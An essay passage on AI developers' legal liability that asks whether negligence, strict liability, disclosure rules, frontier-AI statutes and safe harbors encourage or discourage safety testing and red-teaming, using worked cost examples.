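In Los Angeles, a young woman sued Meta and Google's YouTube, saying she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The jury found the companies liable for harming her mental health by designing their services to be addictive. In June the judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and by July Meta had appealed (ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026)).

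*The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) argues that lawyers are now using the same approach against AI companies. The approach may work less well against developers that publish their bad results. Meta's research was damaging in New Mexico partly because Meta had told the public something more reassuring. If the company in the worked case advertised that its model "blocks fraud", the red team's 30 successes would help prove deception. If it had published those successes before release, a deception claim would be much weaker, but the company would have conceded that it knew of the risk.

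Meta's research also covered what happened to its users. Red-team reports seldom cover this, so a plaintiff would need something like a study of real conversations to make a comparable case.

### Whether liability punishes testing

A company's lawyers may conclude from such trials that research is dangerous. In September 2025 former Meta researchers told a US Senate committee that the company had suppressed research on children's safety in virtual reality, which Meta denied. Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, sees a similar problem in AI, where a system's creators are best able to foresee its harmful behavior but currently have the least incentive to look for it.

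Whether the law creates this problem depends on which developers it makes liable. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of a serious flaw that will cause $50 million of harm if nobody fixes it. A test that always finds the flaw costs $0.5 million, and a fix that always works costs $1 million. If the developer tests and fixes any flaw it finds, its expected cost is $0.5 million plus 10% of $1 million, or $0.6 million. If it doesn't test, the expected harm is 10% of $50 million, or $5 million.

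| Who is liable for the harm | Developer's expected cost if it tests | Developer's expected cost if it stays ignorant |
|---|---|---|
| Only a developer that knew of the flaw | $0.6 million | Nothing |
| A developer that knew or should have known | $0.6 million | $5 million |
| Any developer whose model has the flaw | $0.6 million | $5 million |

Testing is worthwhile for society because it costs $0.6 million and prevents $5 million of expected harm. Under the first rule, the developer still saves money by not testing, while under the other two, testing saves the developer $4.4 million.

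In practice, an ignorant developer won't always lose in court, because victims may not sue or may fail to prove what a reasonable test would have found. But testing still saves the developer money if it expects to be held liable for more than 12% of the $5 million harm, or $0.6 million. Under the first rule, the doctrine of wilful blindness doesn't create the same incentive to test, because merely declining to test doesn't usually meet the doctrine's requirements.

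A court also shouldn't assume that careful companies always test. If the chance of a flaw were above 50%, applying the $1 million fix without testing would be cheaper than testing first.

Shavell developed the general theory in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). As Bajtelsmit and Thistle summarize it in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014), strict liability gives companies the right incentive to learn about risks because they pay for all the harm their ignorance causes. Under negligence, the incentive depends on the details of the rule, including whether a court can blame a company for failing to learn about a risk.

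Kaplow and Shavell argue in a related paper that a negligence rule can even encourage too much testing. Suppose the fix prevents only 90% of the harm. A developer that tests and applies the fix isn't negligent, so it doesn't pay for the remaining 10%, an expected $0.5 million that falls on the victims. The test is therefore worth $0.5 million more to the developer than to society. This seems a minor worry for AI at present.

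Insurance can discourage testing. A developer that tests may learn that its model is dangerous and expensive to fix, while one that doesn't can insure against that risk at an average price. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a risk-averse company may then prefer not to know. Insurers could counter this by charging much more for untested models.

#### When the report makes the damages worse

Even under a should-have-known rule, a developer can have reason not to test if the report leads to punitive damages. Suppose the fix sometimes fails, and juries triple the damages against any developer whose records show that it knew of the flaw. A failed fix then costs the developer $150 million instead of $50 million. If fixes fail more than about 29% of the time, the expected cost of testing exceeds $5 million, and not testing is cheaper again. Society would still be better off with the test, because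 most of the fixes work.

Without any new law, a judge can avoid discouraging testing by reserving punitive damages for companies that ignored the flaws they found, as the jury believed Ford had done with its crash tests. A developer that found a flaw and made a reasonable attempt to fix it should not pay more than one that never looked.

#### When the developer must publish what it finds

Compulsory disclosure can also discourage testing. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models companies that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, a company publishes good results and withholds bad ones. Customers are only somewhat suspicious of silence, because a silent company may not have tested. If disclosure is compulsory, a company can't hide a bad result, so testing is worth less to it and fewer companies test.

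Either rule can be better for society, depending on whether the benefit of extra testing outweighs the loss from results staying hidden. Under strict liability the choice doesn't matter in their model, because customers receive full compensation and the price of each product reflects its risk. That result is less useful for AI, because no payment fully compensates a family for a death, and many people harmed by a chatbot's users never bought anything from the developer.

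These models show the direction of the incentives but not their strength. AI developers also test to meet business customers' demands and to avoid a disaster, and several publish unflattering results.

### Laws that require testing

A legislature can counter the incentive to stay ignorant by requiring companies to test. Polinsky and Shavell note that compulsory disclosure would be desirable if the government could perfectly control what companies find out, because disclosure then couldn't discourage testing. Rane wants regulators to require companies to test before release and to publish the results.

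Recent laws on the most advanced models do some of this. The trade publication The Paypers describes New York's law in *New York RAISE Act*, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Testing and reporting duties for the largest developers | In force |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks; publish summaries of the assessments; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
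| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models that pose systemic risk, including documented adversarial testing | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

The EU imposes the most direct duty to test. Its AI Act, as quoted by DLA Piper, requires providers to carry out evaluations "reflecting the state of the art", a standard that should rise as testing improves. A voluntary code of practice adds detail, including outside evaluation in many cases and reports to the EU's AI Office. California gives developers more freedom to choose their own tests, but a developer that publishes a framework and then ignores it breaks the law.

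These laws also create evidence that a plaintiff can request in discovery. A company can't easily claim that a test the law required was mainly for legal advice. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but a plaintiff can still ask the company for its own copy.

The duties are narrow, however. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident, so the definition doesn't cover a chatbot that writes bank fraud messages or encourages one teenager's suicide. Required tests can be narrow too. Polinsky and Shavell note that American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. An AI developer could likewise pass a required test in English without ever testing its model in Spanish.

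The size of the fine also matters. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million. At the costs in the example above, skipping a required test would save money for a developer with no other liability, unless the developer had at least a 60% chance of being fined the maximum. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a chance of about 4% would be enough to remove the saving.

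### Protecting outside testers

Outside researchers can find flaws that a developer chose not to look for, but they risk losing their accounts or being sued, because jailbreaking usually breaks the terms of use. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules on disclosing flaws, and that companies not suspend their accounts for such testing. Developers that sign the EU's code make a similar promise to independent evaluators who meet its conditions.

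Outside testing helps the public more than it changes the developer's incentives. In the example, suppose outsiders find 30% of flaws before those flaws cause harm, and the developer fixes them. Expected harm falls from $5 million to $3.5 million. But a developer liable only for what it knows still has no financial reason to test for itself, since waiting for outsiders costs it an expected $30,000 in fixes.

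A researcher's protection from being sued shouldn't depend on staying silent in court. A developer that receives a clear report and does nothing has had notice, and a rule that kept the report from a later jury would remove much of the pressure to act on it. A promise not to sue also shouldn't cover someone who uses a jailbreak to steal customers' data.

### Safe harbors for developers that test and act

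Some laws directly reward developers for finding and fixing problems. DLA Piper notes that Colorado's AI Act, which the state passed in 2024 and later postponed, offered a defense for violations that a company found by red-teaming and then remedied. Texas has a comparable defense in an AI law that took effect in January 2026. Both defenses apply when the state enforces those laws, so neither would stop an injured person from suing for negligence.

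A bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025 would protect developers from some civil suits over tools used by professionals such as doctors, if the developers published information about how their models work and where they fail. It would not protect reckless developers.

A safe harbor makes most sense where the law punishes only actual knowledge, because developers could otherwise avoid liability by not testing. It is much harder to justify where developers are already liable for what they should have known. In the example, testing saves them $4.4 million even without a safe harbor, so adding one would only shift the cost of the remaining accidents to the victims.

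Immunity could also lead to worse testing. Suppose a developer gets full immunity for running an approved test that costs $0.1 million but finds only half the flaws. Including fixes, it expects to spend $0.15 million. The better test would cost it $0.45 million more and prevent another $2.5 million of harm, but the developer no longer has a financial reason to run it. Regulators could approve only the better test, but they would have to keep up with an industry that knows its models better than they do.

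It is also difficult to decide whether a developer "acted". A company might find a flaw, apply a weak patch and claim immunity. The court would then have to decide whether the patch was reasonable, as it would in a negligence case.

A narrower rule would protect a developer from punitive damages, but not from having to compensate victims, if it tested competently and promptly fixed what it found. This would remove the worst penalty for keeping honest records. The protection should lapse if the developer changes the system without testing it again. DLA Piper reports that engineers often say a change hasn't affected a chatbot's guardrails, but testing then shows that it has.
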